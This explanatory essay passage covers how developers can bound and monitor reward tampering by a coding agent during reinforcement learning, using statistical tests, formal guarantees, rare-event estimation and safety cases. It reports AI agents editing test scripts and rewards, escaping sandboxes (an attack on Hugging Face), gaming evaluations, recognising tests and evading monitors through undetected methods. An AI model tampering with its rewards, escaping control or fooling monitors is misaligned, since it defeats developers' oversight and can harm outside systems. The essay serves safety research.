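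But a checkpoint restores only the parameters. The developer must also be able to restore whatever the agent changed outside them, such as the script, the stored rewards or the raters' opinions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, restoring a checkpoint could not have undone the break-in. Some damage is also hard to recognise in time. Christiano points out that even where each decision matters little, a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand. An assistant could cause this by gradually changing what its raters want.

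The checkpoint must also come from before the tendency developed, which may be long before anyone noticed it. In the softmax example, tampering stayed rare for thousands of updates before it became common. If the developer noticed it only when the rate reached one half, went back 300 updates and left the script writable, the rate would return to one half 300 updates later. If pretraining had already left the model inclined to tamper, every checkpoint from reinforcement learning would have the same inclination.

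If an agent pursues tampering, the developer also needs a worst-case argument that it can't alter the checkpoints or the test that reveals the problem. This is easier to support than the claim that the agent will never tamper, because it concerns access to a few files and machines. But it has to hold for as long as the agent is in use. Cohen expects a far-sighted agent to behave well until people can no longer stop it, so an agent that the developer can restore during training may become dangerous once copies are running elsewhere.

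### What a guarantee could cover

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that for sufficiently dangerous systems, tests alone can never give enough assurance. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing. A model could also contain a planted behaviour that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. And testing relies on the system behaving in use as it did in the test, which a deceptive system would not do. The paper compares AI safety to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade failed once engineers had better theory.

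Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the coding agent, the world model could describe the operating system's rules about files, and the specification could require that nothing the agent does changes the test script or the stored reward. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of commands breaks this requirement, and this would not require anyone to understand the agent's network.

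Despite the name, the guarantee need not be a certainty. It can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable as the verifier uses more computation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only about 37% for a million.

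Critics doubt that such guarantees are feasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools. He also objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers listed the dangers and examined each one directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson calls for extreme scepticism about claims that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. He points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software, but not the landing itself or a faulty transistor.

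*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing its exact value. The reply also describes a setup in which a powerful but untrusted controller runs a system only while a simple backup controller could still return it to safety. A check looks about two steps ahead and hands over to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers then have to prove only that the system stays recoverable, not that the powerful controller always acts safely. A developer who relies on checkpoints needs a similar guarantee of recoverability.

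The critics have a strong case against trying to prove what goals a large network has, but a weaker one against proofs about file access, since programmers have already built a fully verified microkernel, the core of an operating system. An agent may still be able to get access through the hardware or the people around the system. Even according to the reply, these methods don't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. A guarantee of this kind could therefore cover the coding agent's test script, but is unlikely to cover an assistant that people rate for its advice.

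Theoretical results that seem to rule out guarantees altogether don't prevent a developer from proving that a particular agent can't write to a particular file. One argument holds that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe, because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers regularly prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under strict definitions of all three. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and a generally intelligent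 system always matches or exceeds human ability. This result is a reason to be wary of absolute requirements.

### Whether developers owe a proof

In a 2019 online discussion, one participant pointed out that people who call for proof may mean two things. They may mean that building powerful AI without a proof would be irresponsible, given the stakes, or that catastrophe is almost inevitable without one. The participant was unsure about the moral claim and disagreed with the prediction. Someone can consistently believe that developers owe the public a proof and that catastrophe would probably not happen without one.

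The participant expected smaller failures to appear before catastrophic ones, for the same reasons, so that people could understand and fix them. An AI that works against its developers must at some point have learned that doing so is to its advantage, and people could notice it learning this. Another participant doubted that every failure of a very capable system would show up first in a weaker one, because a system can pursue a flawed measure harmlessly until it becomes capable enough to exploit the flaw. This participant wanted proofs of narrower supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error, and thought an argument for running a system must meet a higher standard than an argument that it is risky.

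The record on reward tampering partly supports the first view. Wu and Tang's small models rewrote their tests openly, and METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour open enough for monitoring to catch. But early failures help only if people interpret them correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over much of safety research, their work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. The resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

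Some researchers are working on a standard between testing and proof. A speaker in *Low probability estimation* considers a developer who can run a model a billion times and wants to know about behaviour rarer than one in a billion. Sampling will probably find no examples, but the behaviour could be much more likely on different inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating how often a search for dangerous inputs would succeed, even if it never has. The center hopes to train models until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small. But training a model to lower the estimate also rewards it for any error that makes the estimate too low, so the plan depends on an estimator that stays accurate during this training.

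## How much a probabilistic argument can establish about a training run

Developers need estimators of this kind because ordinary testing can miss behavior that is rare but still frequent enough to matter in a long training run. Suppose the coding agent attempts 100,000 test tasks with a writable test script and never edits it. It may still have a small chance of editing the script on each attempt, and its training run may contain millions of attempts.

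### From a clean test to a bound

If each test episode contains tampering with probability p, independently of the others, then n episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation replaces ln(1 − p) with −p, which is accurate for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no edits. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. A single edit during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the agent to stop such edits, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier episodes came from a different policy.

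With 100,000 clean episodes, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵. A run of 10 million episodes could then contain 300 acts of tampering, and a monitor that misses 5% of them would leave 15 to earn reward. In the text-puzzle experiments described earlier, about 10 successful groups were enough for one run in ten to learn a rare action, so 15 rewarded acts could be enough for the agent to learn to tamper. Scoring the 285 caught acts at 0 would discourage tampering, but a method that the monitor always misses would still earn reward every time.

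Suppose the developer wants the expected number of missed acts to be at most 0.01, which keeps the chance of any missed act at or below 1%. With the same monitor, the tampering rate would have to be below 0.01/(10⁷ × 0.05) = 2 × 10⁻⁸. To support that rate, the developer would need 150 million test episodes with no tampering, 15 times as many episodes as the run contains.

A better monitor would reduce this number, but the developer needs evidence about the monitor too. One way to get it is to stage acts of tampering and count how many the monitor catches. By the same rule, k staged acts that are all caught support a miss rate of at most about 3/k. For a run of N episodes, the bound on the expected number of missed acts is then

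$$N\cdot\frac{3}{n}\cdot\frac{3}{k}$$

With N at 10 million and a target of 0.01, the product of n and k has to reach 9 billion:

| Clean test episodes | Staged acts, all caught | Bound on expected missed acts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 15 |
| 150 million | 60 | 0.01 |
| 3 million | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.01 |

The third row is probably the most practical, though it still requires nearly a third as many tests as training episodes. The staged acts also have to resemble what the agent would do, which is hard to predict.

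Testers still measure specification gaming, a related behaviour, in percentages. The startup Gray Swan found the lowest rate in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which gamed its evaluations 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Published incidents don't provide a rate. OpenAI warned that the six reports of misbehaviour it released in September 2026 were not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

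### Why the bound may not carry over

The rule of three applies to the policy that the developer tested, but training changes that policy from the first update. In the earlier five-step example, an agent that learned, for legitimate reasons, to list the files and open the script became about 8,000 times as likely to complete an edit, which a test before the run could not have shown.

The training tasks may also differ from the test tasks. Suppose 0.1% of the training tasks are impossible to do honestly because their test cases contain mistakes, and the developer's test set has no such tasks. A run of 10 million episodes includes 10,000 attempts at them, and finding no tampering on the test set puts no bound on how many of those attempts involve tampering. Tampering also gains the most reward on these tasks.

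Another problem is that test episodes are seldom independent. If the 100,000 episodes are 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the agent either always or never edits the script on a given task, then the developer has only 1,000 independent observations. The bound rises to 3 × 10⁻³, or 30,000 acts in the run. For weaker correlation, survey statisticians divide the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

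where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 episodes are worth roughly 9,200, and the bound is about 3,300 acts. Agents that can communicate make this worse. OpenAI's agents shared a message board during the Hugging Face attack, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. The obvious worry is that it will then behave better than in real use, but it can also behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank two models correctly and still give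 the wrong rate for both, and a bound on tampering depends on the rate.

### Testing again during the run

A developer can partly account for drift in the policy by testing saved checkpoints. Testing 100 checkpoints on 100,000 episodes each takes 10 million episodes, as many as the training run. Each checkpoint's bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about five of the hundred could be. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold, the developer needs 99.95% confidence in each, which raises each bound from 3/n to 7.6/n.

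Tampering can also become common between these tests. With 256 episodes per update, checkpoints are about 390 updates apart. Under the faster of the two growth rules discussed earlier, tampering can go from one attempt in a million to half of all attempts in 138 updates. Under the slower rule, this would take millions of updates, so closely spaced checkpoints are much better evidence for some algorithms than for others. Repeating the tests also doesn't correct an error they all share, such as a test set with no impossible tasks or a model that recognises the test folder.

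The developer can avoid the mismatch between tests and training by monitoring the training episodes. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Because the monitor covers the whole run, nobody has to extrapolate from a sample. Suppose it misses each act of tampering independently with a probability of 5% and raises no alarm in 10 million episodes. The probability of no alarm would be 5% if the run contained one act of tampering and 0.25% if it contained two. That is much stronger evidence against tampering than 100,000 clean tests provide.

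But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor's misses are independent. A 5% miss rate could also mean that the monitor always catches 19 methods of tampering and never catches the twentieth. The agent could then use the twentieth method any number of times without being caught. The evidence also arrives during the run, so it can justify continuing or going back to a checkpoint, but not the decision to start.

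### Estimating rates too low to observe

Some methods can estimate the rate of tampering even when no tampering shows up in ordinary tests. Importance sampling, the simplest, concentrates the tests on risky cases and then corrects for how rare those cases are. Suppose one in 1,000 training tasks is impossible. The developer tests the coding agent only on impossible tasks and sees two edits in 1,000 attempts. These tasks contribute 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate. An ordinary sample of 100,000 tasks would include about 100 impossible ones and would probably show no edits on them.

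A related method starts the agent partway through a sequence. In the five-step edit where each step has a probability of 1%, waiting for a complete edit would take about 10 billion episodes. The developer could instead place the agent at each stage 10,000 times and count how often it takes the next step. Each count would be about 100, with an error of about 10%, so 50,000 short trials could estimate the overall probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within roughly 22%. This estimate would cover only one route, however, and the agent may behave differently if it notices that it didn't take the earlier steps itself.

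Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large n

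$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-b}$$

where C and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend the curve.

For the coding agent, a query is a task and the behaviour is an edit. Suppose one task in 100 has an edit probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst task in 100,000 would then have an edit probability of about 1.7%, and the worst in 10 million about 16%. If the agent attempts 10 million different tasks once each during the run, the curve implies about 13 edits. Testing the agent once on each of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly have shown no edits.

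A developer can measure a probability of 10⁻⁶ without making millions of attempts by multiplying the probabilities that a language model assigns to each successive word of a particular edit. This gives the chance of that edit even if the model never makes it. Jones and colleagues mostly used calculations of this kind because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. The result covers only the wording that the developer chose, so it can be far below the chance that the model makes an edit by any means.

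They tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

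The method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the model stays fixed. The coding example also extrapolates across four orders of magnitude, while Jones and colleagues report success across up to three. A forecast like this could still be a useful warning during training, because if the highest edit probabilities rise between checkpoints, the developer can see the trend before the agent has edited anything.

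### Estimating from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center's method of estimating rare failures starts with a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a detector C that marks an output as catastrophic. The quantity to estimate is

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big)$$

For the coding agent, x would be a task, M(x) the agent's commands, and C a check for changes to the reward channel. Suppose C marks an output only if 20 features inside the network are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

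Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the features are not independent. If a single idea, such as "the script decides my reward", activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%. The Alignment Research Center gives a simpler example, in which one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two match. The values always match, but a method that describes each layer separately treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

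The center proposed several ways to pass a probability distribution through a network layer by layer, such as approximating each layer's activity with a bell curve in many dimensions, but none had yet beaten importance sampling in its experiments. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both contributed to the project, published related work in 2024. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton forecast how often a language model would choose one particular word on artificially generated prompts. Tampering is much harder to forecast, because it involves many actions and has no single agreed definition.

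The center also discusses tampering directly, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Training includes no skilled attacks on the vault's sensors, but once in a trillion attempts, even a skilled thief might make a mistake that reveals the tampering. If developers could estimate the probability of *detectable* tampering and train the AI to reduce it, the AI might learn to protect the sensors from undetectable tampering too. The same reasoning applies to an AI that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. It will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so it should be more likely to misbehave than an AI that doesn't plan to misbehave outside of tests.

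The argument requires a detector with at least some chance of catching each kind of tampering. The Alignment Research Center accepts that if some acts have no chance of detection and the AI knows which, the AI could carry them out and still appear harmless. False alarms are also a problem, because if ordinary commands trigger the detector more often than a deceptive agent slips up, the estimates for deceptive and harmless agents look alike. The AI might also wait for an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. The center hopes to build estimates that use all the information the AI or its training process has, but has no method for doing so.

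### A bound on each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes checking each action for harm before the agent takes it. The method starts with many theories of how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It then judges the action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, because the average of the theories' predictions of harm can be far too low when most of the probability is on false theories.

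To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by their current probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Call the set they keep I^α, let τ* be the true theory, and let H be the event that an action x causes harm. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

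$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid x,\tau_i)$$

at every step and for every action. The data don't have to be independent, so the bound survives changes in the agent's behaviour.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Under them, a command has a 0.1%, 30% and 90% chance, respectively, of changing the test script. The weighted average is about 4%. With α = 0.05, the check keeps the first two theories and reports 30%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the third and reports 90%. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0005. With a value that low, the check keeps many pessimistic theories, and the developer doesn't know the right value because nobody knows which theory is true.

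Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if an arm paid out too much. With a small α, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With a large α, the check usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Values in between did about as well as the simple average.

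They also apply the bound to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the record shows it. As in the box and camera example from Michael Cohen, one of the paper's first authors, no data can separate the two theories while the record is accurate. With a small enough α, the check very probably keeps both, so it doesn't have to separate them. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the check can reject the first attempt, whereas a method that counts examples of tampering would need earlier ones.

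The guarantee requires a theory that correctly describes the whole process and has a prior probability above zero. No one yet knows how to compute these probabilities for anything as complicated as a language model's environment, and a neural network that approximates them may have errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit those errors, which would let it fool the check as it could any other grader.

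Small risks also add up over a run. If the coding agent issues 20 commands per episode, a run of 10 million episodes contains 200 million commands. A check that allows a risk of one in a million per command could let through 200 acts of tampering on average. To guarantee an average of at most 0.01 acts per run, the check would have to limit the risk to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per command.

### A safety case for the coding agent

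None of these methods is enough alone, so a developer has to combine them into a safety case for the whole run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development, including training, as well as deployment.

For the coding agent, the case could make one claim about each link between opportunity and wireheading:

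| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: the agent seldom or never tampers | Script and stored rewards on another machine; repaired tasks; clean tests of checkpoints | Routes that nobody thought of |
| Reinforcement: tampering earns no reward | A monitor on every episode before the update; staged acts that it caught | Methods that the monitor never catches |
| Spread: a habit of tampering stays in the tasks where it began | Tests with other folders, tasks and graders | The agent may treat all graded tasks alike |
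| Pursuit: the agent doesn't look for chances to tamper | Audits that offer new chances; study of its reasoning | The agent may recognise an audit or wait |

There is some evidence that cheating learned in training stays within graded tasks, but this is not reassuring about training itself, because every reinforcement learning episode is a graded task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to hack and cheat in graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested grading. When the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it also did harmful things that it otherwise refused to do.

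A cautious developer would therefore set the probabilities of the last two links to 1. The chance of wireheading is then at most the chance that the agent earns reward by tampering at least once. The third row of the testing table puts this at 1% if both bounds behind that figure hold, but each has a 5% chance of failing. If the developer treats those 5% chances as degrees of belief, the total could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or about 11%.

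Bringing the total down to 1% takes nearly three times as many tests of each kind. For example, the developer could allow each bound a 0.25% chance of failing, which changes 3/n to 6/n, and aim for 0.005 expected missed acts. That would take about 8.5 million clean episodes and 8,500 staged acts. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent will find a method the monitor can't detect, more tests of the same kind won't remove that 5%. Isolation helps more, because it closes a route whether or not the monitor would have detected its use.

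The claim about pursuit is the weakest, because it has the least direct evidence and the evidence for the other claims depends on it. Setting the probability of pursuit to 1 in the product doesn't remove that dependence, because the estimates for sampling and reinforcement still rest on the assumption that the agent isn't looking for untested routes.

### How OpenAI's guidelines compare

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

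Several of its guidelines correspond to the first two claims in the table. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should have both AI agents and people review training tasks, and should adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should have checkpoints from the run attack its sandbox, the sealed-off system that contains the agent, to find gaps. A monitor should be able to pause the run automatically. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards, to protect the evidence.

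Two other recommendations concern pursuit. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and block the run if the rate reaches a level they have set. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions in that reasoning. Penalising visible exploits may still push the model towards subtler ones, but its reasoning should remain a better guide than its behaviour to what it is trying to do.

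In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but worried that they rely on listing risks, and doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if something prevented it or the model strategically gave up. This would also improve the statistics, because if one attempt in 100 succeeds, counting attempts gives the developer 100 times as many events to learn from than counting only successes.

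OpenAI was already gathering evidence in stages in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. Starting with smaller runs limits what can go wrong early on, but extrapolating from them raises the same problems as extrapolating from any other test, because a larger run has more episodes and may produce a more capable agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It relied mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it was less certain of a model's alignment at that stage.

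Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. In September it flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Both results are good signs, but two catches out of two are consistent, at the 95% level, with a monitor that misses up to 78% of such events, so a safety case would need many more.

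Outside assessors could supply some of that evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR is to have access to checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records. Comparing two separate searches of the same run gives an estimate of how much the first one missed. Suppose the monitor flagged 40 acts of tampering and the assessors independently found 20, including 18 of those 40. The monitor then caught about 90% of the acts that someone else could find, which suggests a total of about 44.

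This estimate uses acts that the agent really committed, unlike staged tests. But it is too low if both searches tend to miss the same acts, and it depends on what the assessors can see. thezvi quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who object that the agreed terms make it easy for the company to hide what it doesn't want found.
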